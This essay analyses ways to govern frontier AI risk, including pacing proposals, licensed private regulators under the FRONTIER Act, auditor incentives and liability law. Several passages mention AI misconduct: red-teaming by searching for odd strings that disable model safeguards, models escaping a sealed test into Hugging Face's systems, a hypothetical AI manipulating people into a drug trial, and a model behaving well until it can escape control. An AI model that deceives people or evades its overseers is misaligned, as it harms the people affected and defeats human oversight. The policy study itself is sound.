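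These objections are stronger against a private cartel than against planning in general. One of the experts who opposed an exemption wanted government to regulate AI in advance instead. Companies that obey a speed limit set by law are not conspiring with one another, and they do not choose the limit.

### Mistakes that competition cannot repair

The risk of irreversible mistakes would be a reason for planning even if one company built AI with no rivals. Competition can correct an error only while customers and companies still exist and can change what they do. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, a better competitor could not restore that control.

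In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar problem, the development of wild land. They showed that when a decision cannot be undone and the decision-maker will learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. A project can therefore look worthwhile on average and still not be worth starting yet.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose a new model brings benefits worth 100 if it is safe and does damage worth 1,000 if it is unsafe, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it today is worth 45 on average (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000). Suppose also that a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. Waiting is worth 85.5 (0.95 × 90), because nobody releases the model if it turns out to be unsafe. If people could instead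 undo any damage with a total loss of 20, releasing the model today would be worth 94 (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20), and the year of testing would not be worthwhile.

Even without pressure from competitors, a company might still release the model today because it would bear only part of the loss. If it receives the whole benefit but can lose at most 100, release is worth 90 to it and waiting is worth only 85.5.

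By the same numbers, waiting is a mistake if nobody learns anything during the year, because releasing the model afterwards is then worth only 35.5, less than releasing it at once. Amodei thinks this was the trouble with calls for a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two of research on making AI behave as its developers intend (alignment) could greatly reduce the risk.

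Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if it destroys more than about half of the benefit. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports a delay when people will learn something important from it and most of the benefit will remain, but it does not by itself justify an indefinite halt.

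### Who chooses how much risk to take

Two people can agree about everything in that example except how bad the damage would be. If one of them counts it as 5,000 instead of 1,000, releasing the model today is worth −155 (95 − 250) to that person. A person with an incurable illness might accept a risk that a healthy parent of young children would refuse. No safety test can show which of them is right, because they disagree about values.

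Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge has less force here. Competition can reveal which methods work and what buyers will pay for, but not how much risk people who aren't buyers would accept. Even among buyers, it gives more weight to the preferences of those who spend more. If everyone has to bear the same risk, there is a good case for giving everyone a say in it.

Polls suggest that many people would choose a slower pace. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a public affairs research centre, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)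 gives similar figures from seven months earlier, when 63 per cent said too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly.

Roughly one in four Americans use AI chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026), but people can use a chatbot and still want the industry to slow down. Someone who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool and has no noticeable effect on the industry's pace. The same person might gladly vote for a limit that applied to everybody. Rising sales are therefore poor evidence that people approve of the pace.

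The polls show less support for any particular planner. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent said they could trust neither party to handle AI well. It is also easier to want slower AI development in general than to accept a later cure for a particular disease. And a vote by Americans would leave out most of the people who bear the risk.

A handful of sellers should not make this choice alone any more than buyers should. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. Karpf notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, he may be the wrong person to decide how much risk other people should take.

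### What a plan could decide

The mildest form of planning requires a developer to get a licence or other permission before going ahead. Companies still decide what to build and how, and the planner decides whether a particular model is safe enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require government agencies, or testers they license, to examine each frontier model. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei would also keep existing liability law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

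A plan can also limit how fast all developers advance. To stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

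*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's view that AI research should pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

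Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay great benefits and authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how long safety research will take. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal, while Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI reliably safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down only in the US would not be enough.

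A planner could go further and take over the research in a single project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The programme was meant to win the race with China, so it could speed up AI development. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers an international version modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned a global network of communications satellites.

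Courts can also impose a halt, and some people have turned to them because the federal government has not acted. The White House reached an accord with the industry in September 2026, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On 12 November a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued five developers in San Francisco, asking a judge to bar further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment.

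Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Claims Journal reports that they want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. It is hard to tell how much Florida's lawsuit influenced the pause, since OpenAI had endorsed a slower pace that same month.

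These lawsuits combine elements of market steering and planning. The plaintiffs rely on the general law that defenders of the market prefer, but they ask a court to act before the worst harm has happened. If a judge granted the nonprofits' request, one decision would set the pace of development at five of the world's leading AI developers.

### How much a planner would need to know

Stopping or limiting one activity takes much less knowledge than running an economy. This is the best answer to the objection that steering AI by collective decision repeats the overconfidence behind Lange's price-setting board. An inspector who closes a furnace because it might explode mainly has to know about that furnace, not what every user would do with the steel.

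Hayek accepted part of this distinction. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that a government can ban certain poisons or limit working hours without giving up competition, although it should check that the benefits outweigh the disadvantages. He objected to controls on prices and quantities because they prevent competition from coordinating what people do.

A planner may also need only a rough estimate of the danger to justify a ban. With a benefit of 100 and damage of 1,000, releasing the model is worse than never releasing it if the chance of disaster is above about 9 per cent. A planner who has good reason to think the chance is at least 20 per cent does not need a more exact figure. But if experts' estimates range from 1 to 30 per cent, the planner needs a more exact estimate than anyone has.

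The distinction becomes hard to apply when the planner has to define what to limit. Anthropic and its competitors have used AI for years to write routine code and run their chips more efficiently. At the other extreme, an AI might one day build its successor without any human understanding how. Amodei wants to permit the first and prevent the second, but many activities fall in between, and the developers know far more about them than any official does.

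A planner who does not understand how AI research works could also limit the wrong thing, imposing a conspicuous restriction that achieves very little. Lifland's modelling suggests that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are middle estimates with wide uncertainty.

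Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Suppose the cap is 100 units and developers want 150, some to make models safer, some to make them cheaper and some to make them more capable. If officials decide which projects get the computing power, they have to compare the value of very different uses, which is the problem Mises described. If they sell permits instead, officials choose only the total, and the developers' bids determine how it is divided. But the permits would go to whoever could pay most, which may not be whoever does the most for safety.

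Lifting a limit can take more knowledge than imposing one. A judge might halt development because the companies cannot show that their models are safe. But to apply the eight states' condition, the judge would later have to decide whether a self-improving model was aligned with human values, and researchers have no agreed test for that. Lifland concedes that officials who can block models will face disputed judgement calls, but he still thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

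The managers of a single project would need the most knowledge, because they would choose which methods to try and which to abandon, and no rival laboratory would try the ones they rejected. Hayek's objection applies to that kind of plan almost as fully as it did to a state-run steel industry.

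## Regulatory markets, in which licensed private regulators compete under public goals

Deciding what AI developers must achieve takes different knowledge from working out how they can achieve it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose separating the two jobs. A government would set the required outcomes and license competing private regulators, from which developers would have to buy oversight. Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, a company the scheme would regulate. They first applied the idea to AI in 2019, and versions of it have since reached several American legislatures.

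### Why neither government nor industry should write the rules alone

Hadfield and Clark begin with the "technical deficit" of governments, meaning that legislators and officials struggle to turn a goal such as safety into requirements an engineer can test. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not specify how to measure those risks or how much of each is acceptable.

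Chinese authorities have been more specific. One of their standards requires chatbot developers to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Developers know exactly how to comply, but Hadfield and Clark point out that nobody yet knows how the rule affects the models' quality and cost.

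Western governments mostly expect industry standards bodies to supply such details. Most of the engineers who write these standards work for the companies that will use them. This arrangement worked for screw threads and nineteenth-century riverboat boilers because people agreed on the goals, such as preventing boiler explosions. There is less agreement about when a hiring program is biased. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and public regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and they answer to the public in a way that a committee of engineers does not. Hadfield and Clark call this lack of public accountability the democratic deficit of industry. They see the same deficit in AI companies' own safety research, which may be technically excellent but serves goals that the companies' managers have chosen.

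### Who sets the goals, who tests and who pays

The government first sets an outcome for a field. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident that the roads are safe. The government then invites private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, to show that their methods achieve the outcome. It licenses several of them and requires every company in the field to hire one. Each company chooses and pays its own regulator, and can later switch to another licensed one.

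The private regulator does the daily work of oversight. Like a government agency, it may write rules, inspect and impose fines. Its powers come partly from its contract with the company it regulates and partly from the government. Hadfield and Clark hope it will also invent better tools. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to identify the kinds of driving that lead to accidents.

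The government tests the regulators. It can compare the accident records of cars under different regulators, or try to break into drone software that a regulator has approved. If a regulator's results fall short, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, not on how safe they make their customers, because every licence holder must meet the same public standard. A regulator can win business by finding a cheaper way to meet that standard, which is the innovation the scheme is meant to encourage. But a regulator can also cut its costs by checking less, and only the government's tests can reveal whether it has done so.

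### Testing models for bioweapon risk

The article's most detailed example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to see whether they can make it do something harmful. The goal is to reduce the risk that somebody uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon.

The government first announces when it expects to license red-teaming companies and when every frontier developer must have a contract with one. The requirement applies to developers who let anyone download their models as well as those who keep them private.

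The government next needs a test for granting licences. Nobody knows enough yet to set a numerical limit, so it appoints experts to apply a principle instead. Under this principle, a red-teaming company must be able to give "high confidence" that even the best current attacks would not make a model significantly more useful to terrorists seeking biological toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and which current attacks are the best. They advise likely applicants early, judge the first applications, and then re-examine licence holders, perhaps quite often at first. As they learn more, they can replace the principle with more exact requirements.

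Suppose one licensed company employs biologists to question models by hand, while another trains a program to search for strings of odd characters that switch off a model's safeguards. A developer can hire either. If the experts see that the biologists miss attacks that the program finds, the first company has to improve its methods or lose its licence. The experts don't have to design the better method themselves.

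Hadfield and Clark expect demand for regulatory services to attract funding. Nonprofits that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, could grow through donations or become businesses and raise capital.

The example also shows how hard it is to separate the public choice from the technical one. The required level of confidence depends on how much risk people will accept, and here the expert group sets it. Unlike a standards committee, the experts answer to a government, but voters would have only weak, indirect influence on the most important figure.

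### What Hayek and the planners would each recognise

The scheme follows Hayek most clearly in how it searches for methods. Several regulators try different approaches at once, investors fund the ones they find promising, and no official has to know beforehand which will work. The market also gives people a reason to use their local knowledge. An engineer who has spent years building self-driving cars may know better than anyone how they fail, and could start a company that checks them. Hadfield and Clark think such people are more likely than officials, or companies that would rather keep quiet, to notice when AI has made an old rule useless.

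Regulatory markets, like deliberate planning, set a goal that binds everybody. A developer cannot save money by going without oversight, as it can when safety depends on reputation. People who never buy the product also have a say in the goal through their government.

The scheme can also accommodate countries with different requirements. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators that check whether facial recognition treats different groups of people alike. Three inspect developers' training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks panels of people to judge particular cases. One country licenses all seven, a second does not trust the panels, and a third does not trust checks on training data. A developer that hires one of the three statistical testers can sell in all three countries, even though their governments never agreed on a common rule.

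A Hayekian might still object that the signals in this market mostly concern price and delay, which developers notice as customers, rather than safety. A manufacturer that replaces tin with a cheaper substitute can tell from its own products whether the substitute works, but a developer that switches to a cheaper regulator may never learn whether the testing got worse, and has little reason to find out. Information about safety has to come from the government's own checks, so officials need to know less under this scheme, but they still need to know something. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own technical experts and a secure budget for oversight. They also worry that after a serious accident legislators might start dictating methods again, which would discourage investment in new ones.

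### State experiments and a federal bill

American bills usually call the private regulator an independent verification organisation, or IVO. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far several states have taken the idea. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill, backed by a nonprofit called Fathom, failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Connecticut has gone furthest, enacting a law in spring 2026 that sets up a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and certification by one of them will give a company an advantage in court but not complete protection.

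The California and Connecticut measures reward developers for certification, whereas the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, who introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

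The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places developers in three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duty added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
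| Large frontier developer | As above, with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | As above, with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

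The yearly auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's conduct are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment also covers models that the developer uses only internally. The bill counts as catastrophic a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, if it happens in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

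Congress would leave others to decide how to weigh those benefits against those deaths. Each would-be IVO would propose its own methods in its application, and an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether they were adequate. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make the value judgements and private regulators to supply the technique, but the bill leaves much of both to the IVO and the Under Secretary.

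An IVO would have access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not privately negotiate the final wording after seeing it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. A developer that withheld records or failed to reply could face fines of up to $1 million a day. But the text does not itself require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Later regulations would decide when correction becomes compulsory, so an IVO might be more of an inspector than a regulator.

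The government keeps the power to stop a model. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding that the danger remains. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

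The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may already be too high. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less, as Kaplan reported on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The bill would not count these as frontier models, even if a larger model put their developer in the top tier. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold every two years but could only raise it. The drafters evidently expected the danger to move towards larger training runs. If more efficient training made smaller runs dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law.

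The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. IVOs would gain a national market with one set of rules, which makes the business more attractive, but no state could try out a stricter version.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that the bill was before Congress and that OpenAI supported parts of it. OpenAI had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment. Amodei's plan for licensed testers would go further than the bill, because it would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk without having to show that the danger was imminent.

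### Developers who choose their own examiners

Under most of these schemes, a developer chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. AI Frontiers argues that this gives an IVO a financial reason to be lenient, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurer assessing the risk loses money if its assessment is wrong.

A developer choosing an IVO may care less about the fee than about delay. Suppose two IVOs each charge $20 million a year. One approves a new model at once, while the other finds problems that take a month to fix. If a month's delay costs the developer $200 million in sales, hiring the lenient IVO is worth ten times the fee. The lenient IVO can do this without lying or taking a bribe, by running fewer tests or choosing tests that the model is likely to pass, and an outsider may find it hard to object. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's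 *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), designing evaluations that measure what assessors want to know is still "notoriously difficult".

Credit rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities, then chose and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that revenue at one agency, Moody's, from rating mortgage securities and similar products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities each working day, and it later downgraded 83 per cent of them. An agency that acted on its doubts risked losing this fast-growing business. Leniency was not the only cause of the inflated ratings, however, since many people who earned nothing from ratings also failed to foresee the fall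 in house prices.

Hadfield and Clark draw a different lesson from this case. The law shielded the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings, and no government body formally oversaw them. In a regulatory market, the government would check each regulator's results and could shut it down. They add that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one that cheated, and that officials can watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies.

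How well a regulatory market works depends on how often the government catches lenient regulators. If leniency brings in extra business worth 10 a year and losing the licence would cost 50, leniency is profitable unless the yearly chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. That seems achievable for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to compare regulators' records, but it is much harder for catastrophes. If officials discovered careless testing only after a disaster, and the chance of one was 1 per cent a year, the licence would have to be worth 1,000 to deter the same regulator. The government therefore has to attack approved models itself to see what the regulator missed, but it turned to private regulators because it lacked many of the skills this requires.

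Hadfield and Clark's other case shows that formal oversight can fail as well. America's aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Unlike the rating agencies, Boeing had a public overseer, but Hadfield and Clark describe the oversight as grossly underfunded, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported the oversight's failings before the crashes. Their answer therefore depends on the government's willingness to pay for supervision year after year, which they say no design can supply.

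Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Protection from liability is one of the two conditions that Hadfield and Clark blame for the failure of the rating agencies. Few organisations would take on the work without this protection, because one missed danger could bankrupt them. But it means almost all the pressure on an IVO to be careful has to come from the licence.

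The bill's text sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the yearly auditor than for the IVO. A developer and its auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write the rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Applicants would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, disclose their funding sources and check their staff's ties. But even with a fixed fee, the developer could hire someone else the next year, since the text does not limit switching. A ban on switching would remove the pressure that Hadfield and Clark rely on to make regulators improve.

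There may also be too few customers. Hadfield and Clark warn that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI, and the top tier of the FRONTIER Act is meant for only a handful of companies. If four developers shared four IVOs, a typical IVO would have a single customer and could have to close if it displeased that customer. The government would also lose the advantage of overseeing a few regulators instead of many companies. The bill would at least make the problem visible by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they seem.

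### Paying auditors to deter

A government could also try to make careful auditing profitable by paying for it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways of doing so when officials cannot tell careful auditors from careless ones.

In their model, fifty AI companies, overseen by fifty auditors, race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster and usually wins, but it risks a disaster. Each auditor first decides whether to be careful, and each company sees its auditor's choice before deciding whether to do safety work. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one, but loses 1 unit because good tools and staff are expensive. A careless auditor breaks even and catches no unsafe companies.

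The first scheme pays a bounty of 1.2 when an auditor catches an unsafe company. In the second, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, every auditor receives 1.2 but has to give it back if an unsafe company gets past. These are an auditor's average profits:

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
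|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When all companies are unsafe, for example, a careful auditor on a bounty earns 0.6 × 1.2 and loses 1, for a net of −0.28. Under the vigilant scheme, it keeps the payment only if it catches both companies in a race, which has a 0.36 chance, so its net falls to −0.57.

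The bottom row matters most, because companies that can see how careful their auditor is will learn to behave accordingly. Under the bounty, a careful auditor deters companies from cutting corners, so it catches nobody and loses 1. Auditors therefore stop investing in good tools, and companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty would not help, because a careful auditor would still catch nobody. Under the vigilant scheme, a careful auditor keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while a careless one has to return the money. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful, which is 1 here.

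Bova and colleagues then let auditors and companies copy their more successful peers over a long period. Under the bounty, auditors were careless and companies were as unsafe as they would have been without audits. The vigilant scheme made many auditors careful, but not all. Some auditors lapse because, once companies habitually work safely whatever the auditor does, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2 (top row of the table). Carelessness then spreads until unsafe companies return.

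In the published version of the paper, Bova et al. (2024) found that the vigilant scheme stopped working if as little as a fifth of the money went on bounties. They also compared it with a public agency that catches unsafe companies just as often. The agency reduced risk more, because it never became careless, but it also slowed down companies whose work was not dangerous enough to justify it. Private auditors slowed these companies less, because they stopped auditing carefully where it was unprofitable. This advantage shrinks when an accident would greatly harm outsiders, because needless delay then matters much less than a missed danger. The model therefore gives less reason to prefer private auditors to an agency for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones.

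The model does not test the objection that developers will choose lenient auditors, because it assigns an auditor to each company. It also leaves out collusion and competition between auditors, and it assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might reward a friendly auditor with more than any government would pay. The vigilant scheme became less effective when they reduced the number of AI companies from fifty to ten, and fewer than ten companies are now at the frontier of AI development.

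One clause of the FRONTIER Act follows the same logic as the vigilant scheme. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models that it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO would therefore lose its licence for missing a dangerous model, but not for finding nothing wrong with a safe one. However, the developer would pay the IVO and could stop as soon as it received an unwelcome report, while the government might take years to discover a danger that the IVO had missed.

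## Liability and insurance as a price on AI risk

Liability puts pressure on the developer directly, without a licensed examiner in between. If a company has to pay for all the harm its models cause, danger to outsiders becomes one of its costs, like chips or electricity. The company then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Liability thus puts a price on risk, which otherwise has none, just as machines and steel had none for Mises's planners. With that price in place, no official has to work out which precaution is best, because the engineers who know most about a model have a reason to find out.

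In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil agrees with many AI developers that regulators are badly placed to write detailed safety rules. But Weil concludes that developers should therefore pay for any harm they cause, even if they followed the best practice of the day.

### Negligence and strict liability

American law mostly holds a developer liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove that the developer skipped an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil compares this to driving. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests will probably owe nothing if somebody defeats its model's safeguards and uses the model for a huge fraud, even if its engineers knew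 the safeguards might fail.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts to apply it to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

Suppose a developer has run every standard test on a new model, and there is still a 2 per cent chance that the model will do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, which is more than the $150 million the developer would earn by releasing the model. Under negligence the developer would owe nothing, so it releases the model. Under strict liability it would owe damages for any harm, so it holds the model back or looks for a safeguard that isn't standard yet. Strict liability also means the court only has to establish that the model caused the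 harm and how large the harm was. It doesn't have to decide what a careful developer would have done in a field where best practice is still a research question.

Strict liability might keep useful models off the market. Weil replies that expected damages affect a developer's decision only when they rival the benefits, and that society should want caution in those cases. This is right if the developer and its customers receive nearly all the benefits. But if a model also leads to discoveries that help people who never pay for it, the developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, so it may hold back a model worth releasing.

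Weil also accepts that some harms fall outside any liability rule. For example, nobody could sue over AI interference in an election. A developer that publishes its methods may push competitors to rush out unsafe products, but it would not have to pay for their accidents.

### Harm that no company can pay for

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. It reduces the expected harm to society by $5 billion, five times its cost. But a company with $500 billion to lose would go bankrupt after the disaster and pay no more than that. The precaution is therefore worth only 0.05 per cent of $500 billion, or $0.25 billion, to the company, which does not take it. The company would need at least $2 trillion to lose for the precaution to be worth its cost.

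Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay what a court might order. It also has no reason to limit damage beyond its own wealth. A safeguard that halved the damage without making the disaster less likely would also be worth $5 billion to society but nothing to the company.

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 showed how quickly a company's ability to pay can shrink. The company let users talk to chatbots that played characters, and several families sued it over the deaths of minors. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023, when it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). When it filed, it had more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In December it named a buyer that had bid just over $32 million for its platform (*Character.ai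 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property. If the court approves both sales, they will raise little more than $52 million. Someone who won $500 million from the company today could collect only a small part of it.

Character.ai told the court that legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy, but that its business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. According to the chief executive's declaration, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and staff in the first eight months of 2026, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. A company losing money at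 that rate has one more reason to neglect distant liabilities, since it may not exist when they fall due.

### Damages for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by charging developers earlier, for harms small enough that they can still pay. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but Weil would have the court add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victims' losses, because a system that deceives people against its makers' wishes might have done something far worse. As Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

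In the $10 trillion example, suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. A company with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe then expects about one near miss, and an award of $10 billion after each would match the expected harm. If the precaution halves the number of near misses as well as the chance of catastrophe, it saves the company $5 billion and is worth taking. The scheme weakens as near misses become rarer, because each award has to be larger:

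| Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed after each | Most the company can pay | Value of the precaution to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| 100 | $100 billion | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| 10 | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1 | $10 trillion | $500 billion | $0.25 billion |

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a near miss of this kind. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the aftermath in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). OpenAI's models moved through Hugging Face's internal systems for most of four days but touched no customer data, so ordinary damages might be small. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to strengthen the community's defences, and OpenAI has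 not agreed. Under Weil's rule, a court would also have to estimate what the models might have done elsewhere after escaping a sealed test.

Courts would find that very hard. Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, raises four objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would vary widely and leave out much of what experts know. And because the signal would be so noisy, a developer might get more for its money from good lawyers than from safety research.

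A developer might also prevent the near misses without making catastrophe less likely. A cheap filter that stopped a model from manipulating trial volunteers would save the company as much in damages as fixing the model's deceptiveness. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and proposes that awards depend heavily on how closely the risk of the smaller harm tracks the risk of catastrophe. A harm that a developer can prevent only by making catastrophe less likely would then carry the largest award. But the most dangerous system might give no warning, because, as Weil notes, a model more aware of its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

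### Do insurers make their customers safer?

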